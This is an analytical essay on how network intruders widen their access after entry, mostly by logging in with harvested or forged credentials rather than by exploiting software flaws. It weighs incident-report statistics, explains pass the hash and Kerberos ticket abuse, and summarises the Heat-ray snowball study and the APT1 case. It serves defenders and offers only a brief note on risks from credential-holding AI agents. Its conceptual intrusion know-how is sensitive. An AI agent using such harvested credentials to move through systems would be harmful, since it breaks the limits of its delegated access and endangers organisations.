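# How intruders widen their access with stolen identities, and what this means for AI agents that hold credentials

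## Credentials, permissions and the stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a series of unauthorised actions inside an organisation's computer systems. Intruders start wherever they can get in, often on an employee's laptop or a server that faces the internet. The customer database or payroll they want is usually somewhere else, so they have to widen their access to reach it. They can either exploit further flaws in the organisation's software or log in with passwords, tokens and keys that its systems already accept.

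### An invented intrusion

Suppose Marta, who works in accounts at a small company, opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice. The file installs a program that lets an outsider run commands on her laptop with her permissions. Incident reports call this step, when an intruder first gets into an organisation's systems, "initial access".

The intruder reads Marta's files and finds a script that copies invoices to the company's file server every night. The script contains the password for the server's maintenance account. The intruder uses this password to log in to the server. Moving like this from one machine, account or service to another is called lateral movement.

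The maintenance account has full control of the file server and no rights anywhere else. But the IT manager logged in to that server in the morning to repair a printer queue and never logged out, and Windows keeps his credentials in memory so that he doesn't have to retype his password for every folder he opens. Anyone with full control of the server can read that memory. The intruder copies the credentials and uses them to act as the manager, who administers the company's whole domain (the set of Windows machines and accounts managed from one central directory). The intruder can now reset passwords, create accounts and access any machine in the domain. Privilege escalation means gaining stronger rights than the account or program in use already has.

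Expansion covers everything that widens access after entry, including both lateral movement and privilege escalation. The two often coincide, as they did when the intruder took over the manager's account. A credential's reachable access is everything its holder can get to by using it, including through other credentials found along the way. The password in the script was nominally for one server, but its reachable access was the entire company. Password reuse would have shortened the intruder's route. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2020) points out that an intruder can use one local account's password across a set of machines if the organisation has reused it on all of them.

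The intruder did not need a software flaw after the attachment. The server and the directory both worked as designed.

### Authentication and authorisation

To reach the file server, the intruder had to pass authentication, which checks who is asking, and authorisation, which checks what they may do. The *Glossary* for the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as a process in which a claimant proves "possession and control" of something bound to an account. It describes authorisation as a decision to grant access, which a system typically automates by checking the requester's attributes.

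The server compared the password with its record and found a match, then looked up the maintenance account's rights and applied them. Both checks worked correctly, but they relied on the false assumption that whoever holds the password is the person or program it was meant for. A correct password produces the same messages on the network whether it comes from a thief or its owner, so a system that checks only the credential cannot tell them apart.

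Systems can check more than that. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two of three types of proof: something the user knows, something they have and something they are. An organisation can also refuse logins from unfamiliar devices or addresses, or raise an alarm when one account logs in from two cities an hour apart. These measures stop many intrusions, but they are less effective once the intruder is inside, because someone working through Marta's laptop has the right device and address. As a countermeasure, NIST describes requiring the user to do something physical, such as press a button, so that malware cannot use the credential without the owner noticing. An unattended script has nobody to press the button, so machine identities, the accounts, keys and tokens used by software rather than people, tend to depend on possession alone.

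### The main kinds of credential

A credential, in the broad sense common among security staff, is anything a system accepts as proof of identity. (NIST uses the word more narrowly, for the record that ties an identity to a password or key, and calls the password or key itself an authenticator.) Several kinds need a word of explanation:

- A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, which a computer can calculate easily from the password but cannot feasibly turn back.
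- A Kerberos ticket is a temporary proof of login. Kerberos is the login system of most Windows company networks.
- A session cookie is a string that a website hands to a browser after login, so that the site need not ask again on every page.
- An SSH key opens a remote machine, usually one that runs Linux, without a password.
- An API key is a string by which one program identifies itself to another.

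| Credential | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Is possession enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A person's memory, a browser, a password manager, too often a script | Until someone changes it | Yes, unless the system wants a second factor |
| Password hash | Account databases; memory of Windows machines where the user has logged in | As long as the password | Often yes on Windows networks; elsewhere the intruder must first recover the password |
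| Kerberos ticket | Memory of the machine where the user has logged in | Usually hours | Yes, together with the session key beside it |
| Session cookie | The browser's files | Minutes to weeks, depending on the site | Usually yes |
| Bearer token | Memory or files of the program that uses it | Often about an hour, sometimes far longer | Yes, by definition |
| SSH private key | A file, usually in the user's home directory | Until someone removes the matching public key from the server | Yes, unless a passphrase encrypts the file |
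| API key | Configuration files, source code, cloud vaults for secrets | Often until someone revokes it | Usually yes |

An intruder can sometimes log in with a stolen hash, even though scrambling passwords is meant to make a stolen password file useless. Some Windows logins use the hash itself to prove identity, so an intruder who has it doesn't need the password. MITRE ATT&CK lists this technique as "pass the hash". Stolen cookies similarly let an intruder get around some forms of multi-factor authentication, because the session behind the cookie has already passed the login.

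The bearer token is the clearest example of a credential that works for whoever holds it. It is part of OAuth, a standard that lets an application access someone's data at another service without having that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove control of a cryptographic key. Because bearer tokens can be stolen, they often expire quickly. The sample in the standard includes an access token that lasts an hour (3,600 seconds) and a refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens. An intruder who copies both can often keep their access after the hour is up.

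When a user logs in with an SSH key, the server sends a fresh random value, the user's machine signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. The private key is never sent, so an eavesdropper on the network learns nothing reusable. This doesn't protect against someone who copies the key file from the disk. A key locked inside a security chip is safer, because an intruder on the machine may be able to use it but cannot copy it.

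### Harvesting, forging and exploiting

A harvested credential is a genuine one that an intruder has copied from where it was stored or used. Both credentials in the kitchen company's case were harvested. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, lists places where intruders looked for credentials during 2025, including the memory of the Windows logon process, ordinary files, the command history of Linux machines, browsers, password managers and cloud vaults. Intruders can also obtain a genuine credential by guessing it, without copying anything. In password spraying, for example, they try one common password against many accounts.

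Intruders can also forge credentials if they steal a signing key. Many organisations use one central service, an identity provider, to log people in to their other services. The provider writes a short statement of who the person is and signs it with a private signing key, and each service checks the signature with the matching public key. NIST calls such a statement a bearer assertion when its holder can present it, on its own, as proof of identity. An intruder who steals the signing key can write these statements for any user the provider can vouch for, including people whose passwords the intruder has never seen. Each one is a forged credential, a new credential made with a stolen signing key, which systems accept as genuine. Jones and Hardt list the manufacture of bogus tokens as the first threat and recommend a digital signature or a similar cryptographic check, which protects against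 it only while the signing key stays secret.

An exploit uses a software flaw to make a system do what its rules forbid. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* (2017) defines exploitation as taking advantage of a programming error to run the intruder's own code. The kitchen company's intruder could have used exploits. A flaw in the file server's sharing software might have let them in without a password, and a flaw in the core of Windows might have raised Marta's ordinary rights to full control of her laptop.

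Each of the three needs a different remedy. A software update fixes the flaw but doesn't stop an intruder from using a copied password. Changing the password makes the copy useless but doesn't stop a forger, who never used the password. The organisation has to replace the signing key to stop the forger.

Some ways of widening access fit none of these descriptions. An intruder may abuse a careless setting, such as one that lets a program run with higher rights than it needs, or send a phishing message from Marta's real mailbox to a colleague who trusts her. One method can also enable another, as when an intruder exploits a flaw to read credentials from memory.

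### How ATT&CK labels what intruders do

Published incident figures mostly use the labels of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A tactic is the intruder's purpose, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. In the invented intrusion, the password in the script falls under Unsecured Credentials, the login to the server under Remote Services, the reading of memory under OS Credential Dumping, and the use of the manager's account under Valid Accounts. Exploits have different labels at different stages: Exploit Public-Facing Application for entry, Exploitation of Remote Services for lateral movement and Exploitation for Privilege Escalation.

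MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2017) lists the technique under four purposes: getting in, staying in, gaining rights and avoiding detection. Mandiant therefore reports the same figure, 17%, under all four, so readers can't tell from it whether intruders used the accounts to enter or to widen their access. Lateral movement is not one of the four purposes. When an intruder logs in from one machine to another, the technique is normally labelled Remote Services, which by definition requires a valid account. Counting only Valid Accounts therefore misses much of the movement that stolen credentials make possible.

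### The claim

This section examines the claim that intruders, once inside, widen their access mostly by using identities that the systems accept, and seldom by exploiting more software flaws.

This claim applies only to expansion. For entry, exploits were the most common method Mandiant identified in 2025, for the sixth year running. Both findings can be true of a single case. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a web server and then uses harvested passwords to move across the network, the entry statistics record an exploit. Mandiant's entry category "stolen credentials" typically covers cases in which the first sign of trouble was a login with valid credentials, so we can learn little from it about the passwords that intruders pick up later.

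The claim also has two parts that need separate evidence. Showing that intruders rarely use exploits would not by itself show that they rely on accepted identities, because they can also abuse careless settings or trick colleagues from inside. The word "seldom" also allows for cases in which only an exploit will work. MITRE ATT&CK notes that an exploit may be necessary on a machine whose owner has closed off the other ways of gaining rights by configuring it properly.

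AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. They start work with delegated credentials, which let them act for a person or organisation. If identities that a network accepts are enough to move through it, an agent that errs or falls under someone else's control may do great harm without finding a software flaw.

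## What incident records show about entry and expansion

Figures in two well-known yearly reports on intrusions seem to refute the claim. Intruders used exploits in 32% of the 2025 investigations where Mandiant could identify the way in, and stolen credentials in 9%, down from 16% a year earlier. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts exploits at 31% and the abuse of credentials at 13%. One could reasonably conclude from these figures alone that intruders have gone back to breaking software and that stolen passwords matter less than they used to.

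All of these numbers concern entry. Both publishers also recorded what intruders did afterward, and in those figures the order reverses, by a wide margin in Mandiant's data. But the later figures are harder to interpret than the entry figures, and some of them support much weaker conclusions than their publishers or readers draw from them.

### How intruders got in

Mandiant counts an entry as an exploit only if the flaw has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Intruders also got in by persuading someone over the phone to help them (11% of investigations), taking over another intruder's foothold (10%), and using malicious or compromised websites and adverts (8%). Email phishing and insiders accounted for 6% each, compromised suppliers for 5%, and a mix of rarer methods for the remaining 13%.

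Several of these routes give the intruder a working login, though Mandiant classifies them under other names. A group that Mandiant tracks as UNC3944 contacted help desks, posed as employees and asked for password resets or changes to multi-factor authentication, which counts as voice phishing. Other criminals bribed employees or contractors for their company credentials, which counts as an insider threat. The 9% mostly covers credentials stolen earlier or accidentally exposed by an organisation, so it understates how often intruders entered by logging in.

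Verizon instead pools anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. Its 2026 report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents confirmed to have disclosed data to an unauthorised party.

In the previous edition, credential abuse was the most common entry route at 22%, ahead of exploits at 20%. Part of the change since then arose because Verizon now tracks pretexting as a separate entry route. In pretexting, the intruder acts out an invented story in a live exchange, for instance by calling the IT department and posing as an employee who has lost a phone. These exchanges often lead to a login with someone's real credentials, so the same breach could fit either category. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have been at 16% without the new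 category, so relabelling accounts for three of the nine percentage points it lost.

The set of breaches also changed, as Verizon collected more bulk data on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware gangs. A campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of organisations can add hundreds of exploit entries, so some of the rise in exploits from 20% to 31% may come from which breaches Verizon collected. Verizon warns that its data is affected when contributors join or leave.

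Even so, I see no way to dismiss the lead of exploits, because the two publishers gather their cases differently and their figures are within a point of each other.

Exploits lose their lead in Mandiant's separate entry figures for cases in which intruders got into a client's cloud environment. Voice phishing is the most common entry method in those cases at 23%, followed by compromised suppliers (17%), stolen credentials (16%), email phishing (15%) and insiders (14%). Exploits account for 6%.

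### What intruders did next

The technique appendix of *M-Trends 2026* is the most detailed public source on what happened after entry. It lists ATT&CK techniques with the percentage of investigations in which Mandiant staff observed each one. The appendix does not give the total number of investigations, but the percentages rise in steps of about a quarter of a point and fit a total of 412. If that total is right, 0.2% means one investigation and 1.0% means four.

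Mandiant observed the exploitation of an internet-facing application, the usual entry exploit, in 27.7% of investigations, but it rarely observed exploits once intruders were inside. It observed Exploitation for Privilege Escalation in 1.0% of investigations, or about four. Its list of lateral-movement techniques includes some that it saw only once, but does not include Exploitation of Remote Services, the ATT&CK label for exploiting one internal machine from another. The ATT&CK label for exploits that give up credentials is also missing from Mandiant's data.

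Intruders mostly moved between machines by logging in. Mandiant observed Remote Services in 30.6% of investigations, or about 126. These are channels that administrators use every day, including Remote Desktop (22.1%), Windows file sharing (19.4%) and SSH (12.9%). Application access tokens, which let one program access another service, appeared in 5.3% of investigations, and pass the hash appeared in 1.0%.

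The intruders needed credentials for these logins. In 13.6% of investigations they dumped them, copying them from memory or from a system's account databases. The most common target was the database that holds the password hashes of an entire Windows domain (4.4%), ahead of the memory of the Windows logon process (3.2%). In 10.4% they found credentials that someone had left unprotected, for example in the Windows registry. They took credentials from password managers and similar stores in 6.1%, and tried to guess passwords in 4.1%. Forged credentials were rare. Mandiant lists two kinds of forged Kerberos ticket, each at 0.2%.

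Mandiant found data theft in 40% of its investigations. In many of these cases, the stolen data included credentials and notes on the network that would help intruders move further.

| Stage and source | Exploits | Accepted identities |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, all cases with a known route (Mandiant) | 32% | Stolen credentials 9% |
| Entry, cloud compromises (Mandiant) | 6% | Stolen credentials 16% |
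| Entry (Verizon) | 31% | Credential abuse 13% |
| Expansion: moving between systems (Mandiant) | Not on the list | Remote services 30.6%; application access tokens 5.3%; pass the hash 1.0% |
| Expansion: gaining rights (Mandiant) | 1.0% | Valid accounts 17%, the same figure as for entry |
| Obtaining credentials (Mandiant) | Not on the list | Dumping 13.6%; unsecured credentials 10.4% |

A single intrusion can be recorded under both software exploits and stolen credentials. Within three months in 2025, a Chinese espionage group that Mandiant calls UNC5221 exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same VPN product, a device through which staff connect to the company network from outside. Every later step that Mandiant describes depended on credentials. The group read genuine credentials from the device's configuration files, used them to log in to the VPN service, and moved further into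 the network. It searched administrators' command logs and internal documentation for passwords in plain text. At one organisation it exported a backup of the system that managed privileged logins, uploaded the file to a cloud storage service and extracted the credentials outside the victim's network.

### Credentials at any point in a breach

Mandiant's data covers only its own clients, so a second source would help. Verizon counts how often breaches involve credentials at any point, though it does not break the figures down by stage in as much detail as Mandiant does.

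Some second-hand accounts say that 36% of breaches involved credential abuse and others say 39%. Both figures are in Verizon's report. The 39% is the share of breaches with credential abuse at any point, from a chart based on 19,905 breaches that excludes those caused by employees' errors or by misuse of their own access. The 36% is the share involving the use of stolen credentials, from a separate ranking of everything intruders did, based on 19,550 breaches. The slightly different totals don't explain the gap, because the percentages work out to roughly 7,800 and 7,000 breaches. "Credential abuse" is presumably the wider label, covering guessed passwords as well as stolen ones. The 39% is the right figure to compare with the 13% at entry, because both exclude breaches caused by errors or misuse.

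Verizon's 39% figure does not measure lateral movement, because its "at any point" wording includes entry. Nor is it a share of all breaches, because Verizon's chart leaves out errors and misuse. SpyCloud, which sells identity-security products, presents the figure as a share of all breaches and adds "primary method for lateral movement" in its *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

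Credential abuse rises from 13% at entry to 39% at any point, while exploits go only from 31% to 32%. In the previous edition, exploits went from 20% at entry to 18% at any point. The any-point figure can't be lower than the entry figure if both have the same base, so the bases evidently differ a little, and a difference of a point or two means nothing. But if intruders who got in by phishing or logging in often used exploits afterwards, the any-point figure for exploits should be clearly higher than the entry figure, and it isn't in either year.

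Verizon counts a breach once even if it began with an exploit and involved three more, so its percentages don't show how often the same intruders used exploits both to enter and to widen their access.

The credential figures have a different weakness. When a phishing victim types a password into a fake page and the intruder logs in with it, Verizon may record phishing as the entry route and credential abuse as a later step, although the login was part of the entry. Phishing was the entry route in 16% of breaches and pretexting in 6%. If every one of those breaches continued with a login, they would account for 22 of the 26 points between 13% and 39%, leaving about four points that must be expansion. The true figure is probably well above that, since some phishing installs malware instead, and since the 13% already includes intruders who entered with one stolen password and later used more.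 Verizon's data is therefore good evidence that exploits are uncommon after other kinds of entry, but only weak evidence for any particular share for credentials.

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 that identity weaknesses mattered in 89% of more than 750 cases, the highest figure in circulation. "Identity weakness" is a very broad category. On an ordinary reading, it covers stolen passwords, login pages without a second factor, and accounts with needless rights. The figure also does not separate entry from expansion. An intrusion that relied on exploits throughout could still count if one over-privileged account made it worse. The figure is a good reason for an organisation to look after its accounts, but I would give it almost no weight as evidence of how often intruders chose credentials over exploits.

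### What the percentages are percentages of

Mandiant's technique figures overlap because one intrusion can count toward several techniques. Remote Desktop, Windows file sharing and SSH add up to 54.4%, but the figure for the technique that contains all three is 30.6%, because intruders often used several of them in the same network. If Mandiant had investigated the invented intrusion at Marta's company, it would have raised the counts for unsecured credentials, remote services, credential dumping and valid accounts. Adding the 13.6% for credential dumping to the 10.4% for unsecured credentials could therefore count some intrusions twice. The share of cases in which intruders harvested credentials in at least one of these two ways is between 13.6% and 24%.

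The percentages in the appendix also have the wrong denominator for this question, because they are shares of all investigations, including those in which the intruder never expanded. The malware that Mandiant found most often in 2025 came from an extortion campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite, a program that companies use to run their finances and operations. The documents the extortionists wanted were in the program they had exploited, so they didn't need to expand. After intruders exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver, another widely used business platform, Mandiant saw them install a way back in and look around, but saw nothing further. Cases like these raise the entry figure for exploits and lower every figure for expansion. Remote logins must appear in more than 30.6% of the intrusions that did spread through a network, but Mandiant does not publish the number of such intrusions.

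The appendix's headings also do not reliably show what an intruder was trying to achieve, because Mandiant usually repeats a technique's overall figure under every heading where ATT&CK lists it. Valid accounts are repeated at 17%, and External Remote Services, which covers VPNs and similar gateways, has 23.8% both as a way in and as a way to stay in. Sometimes the figures do differ by purpose. Changes to accounts, for example, have 18.7% as a way to stay in and 7.8% as a way to gain rights. The appendix does not explain why Mandiant separated some figures by purpose and not others.

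Investigators also do not apply every label that fits. Remote Services always involves a valid account, so a strict count would put valid accounts at 30.6% or more, rather than the recorded 17%.

Mandiant's figures contain at least one clear mistake. Mandiant prints the list of credential-theft techniques twice, and two techniques, planting a malicious password filter in Windows and tampering with logins on Linux, are listed at 0.2% in one copy and 2.0% in the other. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since no whole number of cases out of 412 rounds to 2.0%. The mistake doesn't affect the table above, but it suggests that nobody checked the appendix as closely as the main text, and it is a reason not to rely on differences of one percentage point.

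### What investigators cannot see

Investigators can only count steps that left evidence. Sophos (2026), a security company with its own incident-response team, says its staff often lack some or all of the logs from the systems involved. In those cases, they can say at most that the intruder had compromised credentials. Sophos calls compromised credentials a catch-all category but still includes it in the evidence for its slogan that attackers "aren't breaking in, they're logging in", although some of those logins may have followed an exploit that nobody recorded.

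Missing logs can also hide exploits on routers, firewalls and VPN appliances. Intruders increasingly work from these devices, many of which cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Mandiant says the devices often hold too little evidence to confirm that someone exploited a flaw successfully. Both gaps bias the records in favour of the claim, because investigators count some exploits as credential cases and miss others altogether.

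Credential theft also goes uncounted, and investigators may mistake a thief's login for the owner's. UNC5807, another Chinese espionage group, recorded traffic passing through network devices and picked out passwords that older protocols send unencrypted. The machines whose passwords it stole this way may hold no trace of the theft. Token thefts seem to be undercounted too. Mandiant saw intruders use application access tokens in 5.3% of investigations, or about 22, but recorded the theft of such a token in only one. Intruders can take tokens from a supplier's systems, or get them by phoning an employee and persuading them to authorise a malicious application. The client's own logs would not show a theft in either case.

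I do not know which of these errors is larger, but the gap they would have to close is big. If Mandiant's investigators missed nine out of every ten exploits that intruders used to gain rights, the real number would be about 40 investigations instead of four. Even if they missed no credential use, that is still fewer than the 56 investigations in which they recorded credential dumping, and under a third of the 126 with remote logins. Exploits for lateral movement are harder to test in this way because the investigators recorded none, but they would have to have missed them in well over a hundred investigations for such exploits to be as common as remote logins.

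### Whose intrusions these are

Neither publisher has a random sample of intrusions. Companies call Mandiant when an incident is serious and they can pay, so its data probably include few small firms and few intrusions that an employee stopped on the first laptop. Technology companies made up 17% of its 2025 investigations and financial firms 14.6%. The sample also leaves out intrusions that nobody has noticed. This plausibly makes the data understate the use of stolen identities, because an intruder who only logs in gives security software less to detect. Espionage cases in Mandiant's data went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases.

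Verizon's pool of incidents is useful as a check mainly because it is wider. It includes cases from insurers and police forces, which see victims who never hire a forensic firm. It still covers only breaches that somebody noticed, and Verizon acknowledges that it often lacks details about a given incident.

SpyCloud and Palo Alto Networks also have a commercial interest in their figures. Both sell identity security, and both published a number that makes identity look like the main problem. The numbers may still be right, but that interest helps explain why a 39% figure for credentials at any point became a claim about lateral movement. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, sells security services too, but its 1.0% figure for privilege-escalation exploits is less open to this suspicion. Mandiant put that figure in an appendix and led the report with the finding that exploits remain the most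 common way in.

### How much of the claim survives

The evidence is strongest for lateral movement. Mandiant's investigators recorded remote logins in about 126 cases and an exploit between internal machines in none, a difference too large for missing evidence to plausibly reverse. Verizon's figures, from a much larger and differently composed set of breaches, offer limited support for the same pattern, since the share of breaches involving an exploit is nearly the same whether one counts only entry or the whole breach.

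The evidence on privilege escalation is less clear. Exploits seem rare there too, but the claim that intruders rely on accepted identities instead only partly holds. Valid accounts have the highest figure on Mandiant's list of ways to gain rights, at 17%, followed by creating or changing a system service, at 16.7%. Scheduled tasks, which make Windows or Linux run a program at a set time, have 11.2%. Neither system services nor scheduled tasks require a software flaw or someone else's password, though intruders also use both to survive a restart, and Mandiant gives the same figures for that purpose. In 6.8% of investigations, intruders took advantage of loose permissions on the registry entries that tell Windows which program to start as a service. That is about 28 cases, seven times as many as for privilege-escalation exploits. Intruders who are already inside seldom seem to need an exploit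 to gain stronger rights, but they may not need a stolen identity either.

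## How stolen logins spread through an office network

The intruder at Marta's company took one credential from a laptop and another from a server. On a larger network, an intruder can keep going as long as the stolen credentials give access to machines that hold more credentials.

### What Windows stores, and why

Windows keeps credentials in memory while people are logged in so that they don't have to retype a password for every shared folder, mailbox and internal website. Microsoft's *Credentials processes in Windows authentication* lists their possible forms, which include Kerberos tickets, password hashes and reversibly encrypted passwords. The encryption does little against an intruder with system-level access, meaning full control of the machine, who can extract the passwords in the same way that Windows does, according to Microsoft's *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview*.

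Windows keeps credentials in memory until the session ends. It opens sessions for remote desktop connections, background services and scheduled tasks, as well as for people who log in at the keyboard. Closing a remote desktop window without logging out usually leaves the session running.

Other credentials are on disk. Windows stores the passwords for services there in encrypted form, so that a server can restart them when nobody is around to type the passwords. Each machine also has a database with the password hashes of its own local accounts, including the local administrator, which has full control of that machine alone. The record that lets people log in to their laptops away from the office is much less useful to an intruder, because other machines don't accept it as proof of identity. An intruder could only use it to check guesses at the password.

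This storage matters most when an administrator logs in. The IT manager at Marta's company exposed his credentials by staying logged in to the file server. He would also have exposed them if he had connected to her laptop to install a printer driver. An intruder with full control of the laptop could have waited for him to connect. Marta's own rights would not have been enough, because Windows doesn't let ordinary users read the memory where it keeps credentials.

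### Pass the hash

Many websites store a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hash cannot log in by typing it, because the site would hash it again and get a different result.

NTLM, the older of the two main Windows login protocols, works differently. It avoids sending the password over the network, so the user's own machine does the hashing. Microsoft describes a login to a server roughly like this:

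1. The user types her password. Her machine computes the hash and discards the password.
2. The machine sends her user name to the server.
3. The server replies with a random number, the challenge.
4. The machine encrypts the challenge with the hash and returns the result.
5. The server passes the result to a domain controller, a machine that holds the hashes of all accounts in the domain. The domain controller repeats the calculation and checks that the results match.

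The password isn't used after step 1, so an intruder who has copied the hash can start at step 2 and return the same answer as the user's own machine would. The challenge changes with every login, which prevents the intruder from reusing a recorded answer, but anyone with the hash can compute a new one.

An intruder with a stolen password hash can log in to any machine that accepts NTLM without knowing the password, but gains only the rights the account has there. A long password is no protection, since its hash is as easy to copy as that of a short one. The hash works until the user changes the password, which may not happen for months. It doesn't work on a login page that asks for the password itself.

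Windows computes these hashes without a salt, which is random data added to each password before hashing. Two accounts with the same password therefore have the same hash, even on different machines.

### Kerberos tickets

Kerberos, the newer protocol, uses two kinds of ticket. When Marta logs in, her machine uses her password to get a ticket-granting ticket from the domain controller and keeps that ticket in memory. When she opens a shared folder, the machine sends the ticket back to the domain controller and receives a service ticket, which proves her identity to that one file server. The file server can't use the service ticket to pose as Marta elsewhere.

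The ticket-granting ticket is far more valuable to an intruder, because whoever controls the machine that holds it can request service tickets in Marta's name. Unlike a hash, it usually expires within hours. But *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) points out that it gets around multi-factor authentication. A smart card can prove that Marta was present when she logged in, but her machine then holds a ticket that works without the card.

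Smart cards don't eliminate hashes either. If an account requires a smart card, Windows replaces the hash of its password with a random one, which doesn't change, according to Microsoft. A stolen copy of that hash could therefore remain usable for longer than a copy of an ordinary password hash.

An intruder can also turn a hash into a ticket. Kerberos begins with an exchange that uses a key derived from the password, and a stolen hash can serve as that key. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) calls this "overpass the hash". The resulting ticket is genuine. To forge one instead, the intruder would need a key stolen from the directory or from the service the ticket is for.

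### When theft spreads and when it dies out

This kind of network can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each account to every machine it can control and from each machine to every account whose credentials it exposes. At Marta's company, one route runs from her laptop to the maintenance account, then to the file server, then to the IT manager's account, and from there to every other machine in the domain. An account's reachable access is every account and machine that can be reached by following the arrows from it.

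How far an intruder gets depends on how many usable credentials each compromised machine holds and how many new machines each credential opens, on average. Multiplying the two gives the average number of new machines the intruder can reach from each compromised one. In a hypothetical network where every machine yields two credentials and each credential opens an average of 0.3 new machines, that number is 0.6. In a second network, where each credential opens an average of five, it is ten.

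| Step | New machines at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | New machines at 2 × 5 = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| Total after step 3 | About 2.2 | 1,111 |

In the first network, the spread dies out. The expected total, including the machine where the intruder started, approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 machines. In the second, the spread grows tenfold per step until the intruder runs out of machines.

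A defence does the most good when it reduces the average number of new machines compromised from each compromised machine to below one. Cutting that number from ten to five only delays the loss of a 1,000-machine network from the third step to the fifth. Cutting it from 1.2 to 0.8 limits the expected total to five compromised machines.

Averages can mislead, because a product of 0.6 could also describe a network of 1,000 machines in which 999 expose nothing useful and one exposes an account that opens 600 others. An intruder who lands on a machine at random will probably get no further. But intruders look around, and one who finds a way on to the exposed machine can reach most of the network.

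A shared local administrator password can expose an otherwise safe network in one step. Suppose the first network has 1,000 machines, and 800 of them are laptops that the IT department set up with the same local administrator password. An intruder with full control of one laptop can copy the local administrator's password hash and use it to log in to the other 799. If each laptop holds two credentials, the intruder can then collect up to 1,600 more. If any of these belongs to a server administrator, the intruder can use it to reach the remaining 200 machines.

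### Measuring the snowball

Dunagan and colleagues at Microsoft built such a graph for a real organisation. They coined the term "identity snowball attack" for an intrusion that uses the identities logged in to one machine to take over others, and then repeats the process. Their system, Heat-ray, finds the changes that would stop it.

The unnamed organisation had 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. Its own monitoring systems supplied a log of the Kerberos tickets issued over eight and a half days in March 2007, a scan of who had administrator rights on each machine, and the membership of every security group (a set of accounts that share rights). The graph built from this data had about 4.5 million arrows, of which 3.7 million were group memberships.

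The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had logged in during the period. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. (The researchers withheld exact numbers above 1,000 for confidentiality.) This calculation assumes the worst case, that anyone who logged in to a machine once will do so again. They also tried the assumptions most favourable to the defenders, that no login recurs and that tickets disappear from memory straight after login. Even then, the median intruder across a sample of 100 starting machines took over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

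Removing an arrow from the graph represents changing a setting in the real network, such as withdrawing a group's administrator rights on a server. Heat-ray looks for a few removals that break the graph into separate pieces. Mathematicians call this the sparsest-cut problem, which means finding the lowest ratio of the cost of the removed arrows to the number of pairs of machines they separate. An exact answer would take far too long on a graph of this size, so Heat-ray traces the shortest routes to and from a sample of starting points and counts how many use each arrow. Arrows that lie on many routes are worth removing.

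But people need some of those arrows to do their jobs, and nobody can judge by hand how much disruption removing each of the 4.5 million would cause. Heat-ray shows an administrator 900 proposed changes at a time to accept or reject. It treats an accepted change as one whose benefit outweighs the disruption, and a rejected change as the opposite. A standard machine-learning method uses these decisions to estimate the disruption from every other change before the next round.

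The changes accepted in the first round withdrew administrator rights from large groups in nine cases, some with thousands of members, and rewrote 69 automated scripts that logged in to many machines with powerful accounts. This cut the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453. After ten rounds the number was 41, a reduction of 96%. The whole exercise took less than three hours and produced 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were acceptable.

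The researchers compared this with simpler rules that used a similar amount of an administrator's time:

| Changes made to the graph | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that could still reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Restrict powerful accounts to one machine each | Over 776 |
| Withdraw administrator rights from the most exposed groups | Over 503 |
| Both of the above | Over 240 |
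| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The researchers calculated the 96% from the graph and did not measure the network after the changes. They also decided which proposals were acceptable, using guidelines they developed after talking to the organisation's administrators. Staff who had to live with the changes might have rejected more of them. A starting machine from which an intruder could reach 900 others doesn't count as dangerous on this measure, although the reach from most other starting machines fell too.

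The graph leaves out firewalls, which would have blocked some of the routes. It also leaves out exploits, passwords in scripts and reused local passwords, which would have added others. The study covered only one organisation, so the exact figures may not apply to other networks. The general result is more convincing, because the snowball still occurred under the assumption most favourable to the defenders, and because large organisations commonly have a few groups and accounts with very wide rights.

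### APT1

In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack on a large company's internal network. In *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, Mcwhorter (2013) announced evidence linking a group of intruders to a unit of the Chinese army, and a record of the group's economic espionage against 141 victims since 2006.

APT1 typically broke into networks by email. In April 2012 it sent Mandiant a message that appeared to come from the company's chief executive and linked to a malicious file, but nobody opened the file. Once inside a network, the group mostly used publicly available tools to copy password hashes. Mandiant (2013) lists seven tools that extract hashes from a machine's memory or registry, and an eighth that logs in with a hash in place of the password.

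The group also ran the same script on at least four victims' networks to list local accounts, shared folders, other machines and the members of the domain administrators' group. The intruders could then see which accounts were worth stealing. They used stolen credentials to connect to other machines and ran commands there through Microsoft's administration tools. Mandiant notes that such activity is hard to detect because real administrators do the same things.

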